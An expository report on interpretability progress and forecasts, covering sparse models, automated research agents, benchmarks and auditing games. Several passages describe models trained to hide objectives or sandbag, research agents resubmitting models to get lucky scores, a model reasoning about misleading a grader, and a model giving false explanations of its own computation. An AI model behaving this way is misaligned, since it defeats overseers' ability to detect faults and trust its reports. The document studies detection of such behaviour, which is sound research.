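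The main obstacle is the loss of capability. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the computing power available for training grew fourfold a year, this difference alone would put them about three to five years behind ordinary models. An audit of a model several years behind would not satisfy the third question for 2041. The researchers also had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they thought sparse models would probably never reach the frontier.

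The researchers suggested two ways around this. One is to study understandable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for the same patterns in frontier models. The other is to train a sparse model that covers only an important subject, such as deception, alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test on a four-layer model, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, and the translated change made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on code punctuation, had a weaker effect.

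A bridged model for reasoning about people might be good at detecting such reasoning. To support a claim that the reasoning is absent, the model would also have to cover the physics problems where such reasoning might appear unexpectedly, and its subject would then no longer be narrow.

### Can AI label the features?

People can't label modern dictionaries by hand. Spending one minute on each of the 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Language models can label the features instead. One model writes a label, and another uses it to predict where else the feature will be active. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way in 2023 to explain the neurons of its much older model GPT-2.

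The labels are easy to produce, but they can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues examined features for addition, where they could test every pair of numbers in a range. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From sample texts alone, they had taken it to stand for any sum ending in 5, which would include 2 + 3. They expected such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can test all the possible inputs.

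Korznikov and colleagues showed with partly random dictionaries that an automated score can also fail to reveal bad features. A label can therefore predict when a feature fires even if the feature is not one of the units the model uses.

Interpretability agents go beyond labelling by choosing inputs, running experiments and revising their explanations. MAIA, a system that MIT researchers described in 2024, did this for parts of image-recognition models. Such an agent might have corrected the mistake about addition by trying 2 + 3.

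### Can AI do the research?

If AI systems could invent better methods, human time would matter less. The best recent evidence that this might be possible comes from a related field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train bad behaviour out of other models. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

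For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

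The leading method improved behaviour in all ten cases on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held for models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

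The comparison favours the agents. They could learn from their results and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never saw its results. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. So a model can help improve a more capable one, at least where an automated test can measure the improvement.

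None of this work involved explaining what a model computes. The agents succeeded because they had a score to improve, and interpretability research rarely has one. Chen and colleagues note that their approach doesn't work when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. An AI modeling humans in one physics run out of a thousand would be such a failure.

Agents could try thousands of detectors and use the test in the third question for 2041 to score how well each one finds the planted reasoning about people. Present agents might do this well, but they might also find a detector that recognises the planting rather than the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The opposing team would therefore have to plant the reasoning in several different ways and keep some of them secret.

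Open-ended questions are a harder test of research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

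The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. Their scientific judgement was much worse. They proposed sensible hypotheses, then abandoned them after small tests on data they had picked or made up. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither used half of its budget for running the model. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

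In one of the failures, an agent had to find a way to detect when a model's input data had changed in character. It tried six signals, including some from the model's internals, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. An agent that audited physics runs in the same way might try a few probes for models of people, find none, and report that there were none.

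The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, so the problem was not confined to one model. Newer models may already do better. The two studies are compatible because agents can search very effectively when a program can score each attempt, but are much less reliable when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

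### Why checking may remain the bottleneck

Suppose an explanation takes a person four hours to produce and one hour to check. If AI produces it with no human work, people can still get through only five times as many explanations as before. To go faster, they have to automate the checking too, or accept explanations that nobody has checked.

The explanation of the bracket circuit was easy to check because it predicted a specific mistake, and anyone could run the model to see whether the mistake happened. The claim that a model did not reason about people in a particular run is much harder to check, because neither an auditor nor an agent can be sure of having varied the right facts about those people.

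*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), describes how automating alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. AI systems doing this research could therefore make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The finished work would look convincing, and developers would be confident in an unsafe system.

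Adding more AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of false explanations and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% still get past both, and the checkers' agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 served as both the researcher and the monitor. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed, though the hidden benchmark gave some protection that did not depend on it.

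Auditors could measure the checkers' miss rate by mixing false explanations in with the ones they review. For instance, they could take a run in which a model is known to have relied on its prediction of an engineer's taste, write a plausible account that mentions only loads and materials, and see whether the checkers reject it. Auditors could automate most of this test, and it would catch carelessness and many shared blind spots. It would be less useful for errors that nobody knows how to imitate, such as missing the influence of a concept that people do not have.

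## How have earlier predictions about interpretability turned out?

Few predictions about interpretability have been precise enough to score. Those few suggest that sceptics underestimated what researchers would find inside neural networks, and that enthusiasts expected practical uses too soon. The evidence for both is thin, and hardly any of it concerns claims that something is absent from a network.

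### Would neural networks always be black boxes?

Many researchers once assumed that nobody would ever be able to follow the workings of a trained network. In 2019 Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, thought that nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress in understanding image-recognition networks, and that many people had believed it was impossible to really understand them.

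The strongest version of the view, that no part of a neural network can be understood, was wrong. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that researchers understood some parts of networks well enough to write the weights by hand. Writing weights by hand is a demanding test of an explanation, because a network built from a mistaken one would probably work badly.

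Olah also described critics who accepted that researchers were beginning to understand image networks, but expected the approach to fail on models that were very large, used language, made plans or learned by trial and error. Researchers have since found understandable structure in all four kinds. They have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, changed the rhyme that Opus 4.6 was planning, and extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero. But the critics were partly right about the method. Olah's team had mostly studied single neurons, and researchers needed new tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to make similar progress on language models.

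A weaker version of the black-box view, that nobody will ever understand the whole of a large network, may still be true. The view can't be scored, because people who called networks black boxes rarely said which version they meant, and a claim that something will never happen has no date on which to check it.

### What did Olah expect in 2019?

Olah's most distinctive prediction in 2019 was that models would become harder to understand as they improved, then easier, then harder again. He thought very simple models were easy to understand because a person could follow every step, while somewhat better models were confusing because they lacked the capacity to form the concepts they needed and relied on muddled substitutes. Still better models would form clear, recognisable concepts. Once models passed roughly human ability, their concepts would remain clear but become increasingly alien.

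His evidence for the middle of this curve was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the idea on nine image networks in 2023. They showed volunteers images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. The volunteers did no better on larger networks or on those trained with more data, and none of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

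This counts against the prediction, at least for single units in image networks. It may not hold for language models, where researchers now study features spread over many units. But the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, and the dictionaries for GPT-4 missed much of what the model relied on. Neither result suggests that models become easy to read as they approach human ability.

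Later evidence has supported the last part of the curve better. When asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would fall on it, Olah offered what he called wild speculation. He supposed that the program had concepts no human player had, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. Four years later, in a chess study by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters learned from concepts found in AlphaZero, which supported this hope.

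Olah expected impressive results to come fairly easily over the following few years, because so few people had looked. He was right by most standards, although "impressive" is a matter of taste. He also expected interpretability to suit small groups, who could study models they could not afford to train. He was only partly right about this. Outsiders can now use good public tools on open models, but Anthropic produced most of the work on its own frontier models, because outsiders cannot inspect those models' activations.

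Olah also hoped that machine learning researchers would design models by understanding them, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever scored best. He helped to found a journal, *Distill*, partly so that researchers could build careers on such work, but he recognised that understanding would struggle to compete with trial and error. *Distill* stopped publishing in 2021, and developers still improve models largely through scale and experiment.

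Olah also hoped that researchers would learn to win an "auditing game". In this game, one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah's team wanted tools that would catch such problems reliably.

Anthropic reported a similar contest in March 2025. Four teams investigated a model it had secretly trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and three found the problem. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Interpretability helped, but the successful teams also used other methods, so this was an easier game than Olah's. Every team examined the same faulty model, so the contest could not measure how often auditors would miss a problem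 in another model or report one that wasn't there.

### What did Olah hope for in 2021?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood involved about 50,000 weights. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. He was optimistic about closing the gap because large models might be easier to understand in some respects, and people might be willing to put a lot of labour into audits if the stakes were high enough. He also thought researchers might find larger structures made up of many circuits, much as biologists study organs as well as cells.

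Another reason was that networks contain repeated circuits. An image network may detect curves at many angles with rotated copies of one circuit, so a researcher who understands one copy largely understands the rest. Such repetition can reduce the work tenfold. Closing a gap of several millionfold would take six or seven reductions of that size.

The hope has only partly come true. Researchers have since applied interpretability tools to far larger models, but mostly by accepting less complete explanations. The circuits that Gao and colleagues explained in 2025 are closer to Olah's original standard, but they came from small models.

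Olah also said that if complete understanding proved impossible, the next best outcome would be to understand one important part of a model, so that people could tell whether the model was being manipulative at a given moment. Failing that, tools might catch some problems with some probability.

Developers have achieved the last of these goals. Anthropic used its tools to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data and to reveal Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning about how to mislead a grader. Nobody has reliably achieved the middle goal, which Garrabrant considered hopeless earlier the same year.

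### What did forecasters expect from sparse autoencoders?

The most precise predictions concern sparse autoencoders. In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things the paper might contain and gave each a probability. He had criticised interpretability for producing few useful tools.

He considered three of them likely. He gave a 99% chance that people would judge whether the texts that activated a feature had something in common. He gave 95% to experiments that changed a few hand-picked features, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. The other seven were mostly practical uses, many of which would have to beat existing methods. He gave 25% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the autoencoder's training data, 5% to fixing a new fault that did not appear there, and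 between 5% and 20% to each of the other five.

The three likely items happened and the other seven did not. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's output, but the modified model had little practical use.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

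B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Casper's ten forecasts score about 0.02, which is excellent, but he was predicting a paper that was nearly finished, and he had noted that the three likely items had all appeared in earlier work.

Casper judged the paper by a different score: the number of the ten items that happened minus the number he expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74 and three items happened, so the paper scored −0.74, and he concluded that it had fallen short of expectations. This is weak evidence of disappointing progress, because his own probabilities gave a 33% chance that none of the seven unlikely items would happen, assuming they were independent.

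A longer test came from the Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, where people bet play money on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the other seven. The market resolved "no". Its creator presumed this was correct and gave people a few days to object. The result shows that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not quickly become useful in most of these ways, though researchers may have achieved one or two of them.

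Later in 2024, Casper published eight more forecasts about the next paper on the subject from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could, and between 10% and 20% to each of the other seven. Rohin Shah replied that DeepMind's team would probably write up any one of these successes in its own paper, or might publish a negative result. He suggested forecasting what would happen by a fixed date instead. His objection is a good reason not to score these eight forecasts, because their outcomes depend on which paper counts as the next one.

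At about the same time, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, set up a prediction market on whether sparse autoencoders would beat other methods at a practical task within a year. The market stood at 63% when Casper wrote, and he thought it should be higher. A single outcome is little evidence of whether a 63% forecast was accurate, so the forecast is most useful as a record of what informed people expected shortly before DeepMind published its own test.

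### DeepMind's test in 2025

In March 2025, Nanda's team reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Such a detector has to work on prompts unlike those used to build it, because people keep inventing new ways around a model's safeguards.

The researchers had good reason to expect the autoencoders to help. An ordinary linear probe can use anything in the activations, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features might ignore those differences and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

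The prediction did not hold. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on new kinds of prompt. Training autoencoders specifically on chats closed about half the gap. A likely explanation is that the autoencoders left out some of the information the ordinary probes used.

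The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them, but expected to keep using them as one tool among several. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, after comparing probes on 113 datasets. Adding autoencoder features to ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

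Other researchers replied that these tests used sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in June 2025 that the method is poor at acting on concepts people already know, but good at discovering concepts they don't. Harmful intent was a known concept, so an ordinary probe could be trained on labelled examples of it, which is impossible for a concept nobody has thought of. Anthropic continued to use autoencoder features to explore, and its 2026 investigation of Claude Mythos Preview relied on them to choose transcripts for people to read.

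The reply is convincing, but it gives sparse autoencoders a smaller role than many hoped for in 2024. An auditor looking for a known kind of reasoning about people should probably start with a probe. A sparse autoencoder may still help find unknown kinds, though it cannot show that the auditor has found them all.

### How many of Nanda's 200 problems did researchers solve?

In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability to help newcomers find something to work on. The title of Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) is misleading, because the market counted problems for which the list showed existing work. The count could therefore include problems that someone had worked on without success, and omit solved problems if nobody had updated the list.

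When the market opened in July 2023, 12 problems had work listed. By the start of 2025 there were 29, with 28 shown in one copy of the list and one more in a second copy. The market's creator rounded 14.5% down and resolved the market at 14%.

At one point before the market closed, the price on Manifold was 23%, or 46 problems, so traders had expected considerably more. But only eight people took part, and the price may reflect one or two opinions.

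The count also rose more slowly over time. It reached 12 within about seven months of the list's publication (1.7 a month), then grew by 17 over the next seventeen months (one a month). Research itself may not have slowed. Researchers may have picked the most attractive problems first, and many turned to sparse autoencoders after 2023. People may also have lost interest in updating the list.

### Will people know the true reasons for an AI's choices in 2028?

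In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey to cover interpretability. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand".

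According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 912 people answered. The summary gives 5% for the first group below, but its figures then add up to only 80%, so the table uses the 26% that Grace and colleagues report.

| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10% to 40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60% to 90% | 15% |
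| Above 90% | 5% |

The average forecast was about 36%, using the midpoint of each range. Most respondents were sceptical, but one in five thought success was at least likely.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the clear but false explanation that it had carried the one. Inside the model, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. More recently, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to earn a reward it never mentioned. Two years remain, and the question may be hard to settle even then, because it sets no threshold for how often an explanation has to be correct.

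Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately in 2043, two years after Garrabrant's forecast period ends. The median answer was about an even chance. This condition is easier to meet in one respect than the one in the 2028 question, since a few systems would be enough. It also differs from Garrabrant's problem, in which overseers have to find out what a system is thinking about even if it doesn't explain itself honestly.

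Few of the respondents were interpretability specialists, and their expectations about AI in general were changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the next survey, describes advanced AI in its title as coming "sooner than we thought". It is harder to forecast how well typical systems will be explained when researchers disagree so much about what those systems will be.

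### The record so far

The table lists the predictions clear enough to judge at least roughly. Apart from the survey question, it omits forecasts that are still open, such as the goal of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The label "hope" also covers goals. If a hope has no deadline and hasn't been met, we can say only that it is unmet so far.

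| Made | Prediction | Due | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Olah: impressive results will come fairly easily | Next few years | Forecast | Right |
| 2019 | Olah: models become easier to read as they approach human ability | None | Forecast | Wrong so far for image networks |
| 2019 | Olah: the research will suit small groups | None | Forecast | Partly right |
| 2019 | Olah: people can understand a superhuman program's concepts | None | Hope | Met for some chess concepts in 2023 |
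| 2019 | Olah: auditors will reliably find planted faults | None | Hope | Partly met in 2025 |
| 2019 | Olah: researchers will design models by understanding them | None | Hope | Unmet |
| 2021 | Olah: careful circuit analysis will reach large language models | None | Hope | Unmet at the original standard |
| 2023 | Segerie: nobody will find new concepts in AlphaZero | None | Forecast | Wrong by October 2023 |
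| 2023 | Surveyed researchers: users probably won't know an AI's true reasons | 2028 | Forecast | Open, but looks right |
| 2023–24 | Traders: 23% of Nanda's problems will have listed work | Start of 2025 | Forecast | Too high, at 14% |
| 2024 | Casper: three demonstrations are likely and seven other results unlikely | Anthropic's next paper | Forecast | Right on all ten |
| 2024 | Market: will researchers achieve at least eight of Casper's ten items? | May 2025 | Question | No |

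### Do discoveries come early and practical uses late?

The table only partly supports the idea that discoveries arrive sooner than people expect. Segerie's doubt about AlphaZero is the clearest example. Olah's memory of 2013 is another, although nobody seems to have written those expectations down at the time. But researchers listed work on fewer of Nanda's problems than traders had expected, and larger image networks did not become easier to interpret.

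The evidence that practical uses arrive late is somewhat better. Reliable auditing and deliberate design have taken longer than Olah hoped, and most of the uses on Casper's list did not arrive within a year. But these uses were late only compared with people's hopes. Casper had given each of the seven a probability of 25% or less, so anyone who relied on his forecasts had little reason to be surprised.

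The result also depends on what counts as a use. Casper thinks an interpretability tool is useful for engineering only if it does a job better than other methods can. In late 2024 he thought only the chess study had clearly met this standard, and only just. Practical uses are still rare by that standard, but they have become fairly common since then if a tool only has to help developers find a fault before they release a model.

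Selection bias could explain much of the apparent pattern. Seven of the twelve rows come from one unusually successful researcher, and people still discuss his old opinions partly because his field grew. Enthusiasts whose methods failed left fewer records, and sceptics who expected no progress had little reason to publish predictions with dates. The last two rows also share one list of items and one technique, so they are hardly separate evidence.

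Even without these problems, the sample would be too small to show that forecasters tend to be too optimistic. Suppose that five independent predictions about practical uses came due and four proved too optimistic. If each prediction were equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, at least four of the five would still prove too optimistic about 19% of the time.

The time between a method's invention and its first use may be a better guide, because it doesn't depend on who wrote down a forecast. Olah said it took him about two years to work out how to use DeepDream, which makes images showing what a network responds to, as a scientific tool. Sparse autoencoders for language models appeared in 2023, and by early 2026 Anthropic was using them in its pre-release investigations. Attribution graphs came into use there less than a year after they were invented. All three are tools for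 finding things in a network, and no one has yet invented a method that can support a claim that something is absent from a frontier model.

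## What can be measured, and how fast is it improving?

Researchers can measure how well their tools find things that someone has planted in a model or already knows to look for. Several of these measures appeared in 2025, and scores on some have risen. None measures how often a tool would miss a model that was reasoning about people, and they are all too new to show a trend.

A good indicator for Garrabrant's forecast would need four properties. Somebody has to know the right answer, because otherwise a tool can score well with an explanation that is merely plausible. Scores from different years have to be comparable. The test has to stay difficult, because it can't show progress once every method scores near the maximum. The score also has to be relevant to one of the four levels of success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the field lacks widely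 accepted standards for benchmarks. It also leaves open whether explanations of a network have an objective right answer.

### Why counting effort or features is not enough

Researchers, papers and funding are the easiest things to count, but they measure effort, which could double without bringing anyone closer to showing that an AI is not reasoning about people. These counts would still help a judge in 2041 decide whether people had really tried, as Garrabrant assumed when making the guess.

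The number of features researchers have found is no better a measure of understanding. It rose steeply between 2023 and 2024, mainly because Anthropic trained larger dictionaries on a larger model, and anyone with enough computing power can increase it further.

### How well can researchers locate a circuit?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, compares methods on the same models and tasks. In one half of the benchmark, a method has to find the circuit behind a behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The method ranks the model's parts, or the connections between them, by importance. The testers keep the highest-ranked ones and give all the others the values they would have had for an altered prompt. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

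f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is how strongly the network's output favors the right answer over the one that would fit the altered prompt, and "empty" means the testers have replaced every part of the network. If the full network scores 5, the empty one scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, then f is 3/4, or 0.75.

The testers repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so 0 is perfect. The scores conflict when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. For example, an f of 1.3 improves the CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in the CMD.

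In the first results for Llama-3.1 8B, the best methods had a CMD of 0.01 on sentences like the one about the apple and 0.18 on difficult school science questions. Circuits chosen at random scored 0.74 on both. The easier task therefore already had almost no room for improvement.

Three teams submitted eight methods to a late-2025 contest for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the entrants matched or beat the strongest existing methods on many tasks, but mostly by small amounts. For example, on multiple-choice questions in the small model Qwen-2.5, the best CMD (lower is better) fell from 0.05 to 0.04. On the same questions in Llama, one entry that did well elsewhere scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of an existing method. The best method also depended on which of the two summary scores the judges used.

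The choice of summary mattered even more in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), which compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with the earlier MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92. These averages can't be compared with the 2025 figures for connections, because the new circuits consisted of whole parts of the model.

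Mueller and colleagues trained one small model to use a particular circuit, so they knew which connections a method should find. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44. The method that tests connections one at a time, by actually replacing each of them, scored only 0.28, though it had the best CMD of all on GPT-2. Its low score may be partly because it is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Even so, a good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. The late-2025 contest results include no scores for the new methods on the small model.

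Understanding a circuit also requires explaining what its parts do, not just locating it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces what it calls the first benchmark for AI agents that produce such explanations. An auditor needs them because a list of important connections does not show whether those connections concern an engineer or a bridge.

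### Can researchers find one variable inside a model?

The other half of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is closer to level 2. A method has to find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The testers run it again on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copy the features that the method identified as the carry from the second run into the first. If the method identified them correctly, the answer should drop from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

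Distributed alignment search was the best of the first methods. It uses examples of the desired effect to find the directions that produce it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw activations. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over its layers.

| Variable | Best first method, April 2025 | Best new method, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The continent a city is in | 75% | 84% |
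| The country a city is in | 58% | 70% |
| The language of a city | 63% | 72% |
| The position of the right answer in a list | 77% | 81% |
| The carried one in addition | 54% | 53% |

The gains for cities are substantial, although all the new scores came from one team. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method can appear to find a variable that the model does not contain. But a simpler version of the team's method did about as well as the flexible one, so flexibility is less likely to explain the gains here.

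The last row is the most relevant to absence claims. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carried one, or may represent it in a form the methods can't find. Either is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers without carrying. An auditor who searched for a model of the engineer's taste and found none would also have difficulty telling whether it was absent or the methods had missed it.

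### Do the scores for dictionaries measure quality?

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One test trains a probe that may use only a few of the autoencoder's features, then checks how well it recognises properties such as a person's profession. Another, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the features most closely tied to one profession. If the autoencoder is good, this should make the probe for that profession less accurate without affecting the probes for other professions.

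The most useful results come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits the tests themselves. Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random numbers. The most reliable test, a version of the probing test with 113 datasets, gave an average accuracy of 80%, and a difference of 0.8 percentage points between two dictionaries would be enough to trust. Targeted probe perturbation, with 50 features deleted, gave an average score of 0.094, and two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 for a comparison of single runs to mean much.

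When 500 features were deleted, the perturbation score fell as training went on, so an untrained dictionary would have seemed better than a trained one. A related test of whether deleting features can remove a bias had the same fault. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

He also trained four slightly different versions of one design, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different version scored best for each set of starting points. A small improvement published after a single run may therefore be due to chance.

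*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a method can steer a model's answers towards a chosen concept and whether it can detect a concept. For steering, a language model judges whether each answer expresses the concept, still follows the user's instruction and reads well. Simple methods initially beat sparse autoencoders. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison was unfair to autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and label the features, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference method, which trains a small set of extra weights.

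Much of this apparently rapid progress may come from using existing features better. People also had to know which concept they wanted, so the improvement helps more with level 2 than with finding an unexpected kind of reasoning.

### What happened in the first auditing games?

An auditing game tests a whole investigation. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to discover it.

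For its March 2025 game, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three could examine the model's training data and its internals, including features from a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only chat with the model and didn't find it. The result shows that fuller access helped, but not how much of the help came from the internals and how much from the training data. Every team also knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game didn't test whether they would raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

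The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Under certain conditions, two of them performed worse than they could. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, be no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was, and support their accusations with understandable evidence.

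The auditors spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers, trying different prompts and probing activations for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and the ability to train the models, they raised their total to two correct, still fewer than guessing would give on average.

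The probes detected one sandbagger on many tasks, so they were more useful than behavioural tests. But the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust the probes. Training a model on a single correct answer was the most effective technique. It restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved a harmless model too.

Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models, including those in a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. The game is still a useful warning, because the auditors had strong tools and knew what kind of fault to look for, yet could not clear any harmless model in the first phase. To meet the standard in the third question for 2041, auditors would have to clear nine in ten harmless models.

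### How much do internals add to behavioural tests?

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have replaced the human auditors with AI agents, first on Anthropic's original model and then on a larger collection. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

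With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals, by using a second AI to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the internals helped most on the easiest group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did worse with these tools than without them.

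In one of the behaviours, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped to find this. On the models with weaker training against confessing, a tool that made the model write its user's next message found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs, because the imagined users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The model clearly distinguished Anthropic researchers from other people, but this was easier to detect in its writing than in its activations.

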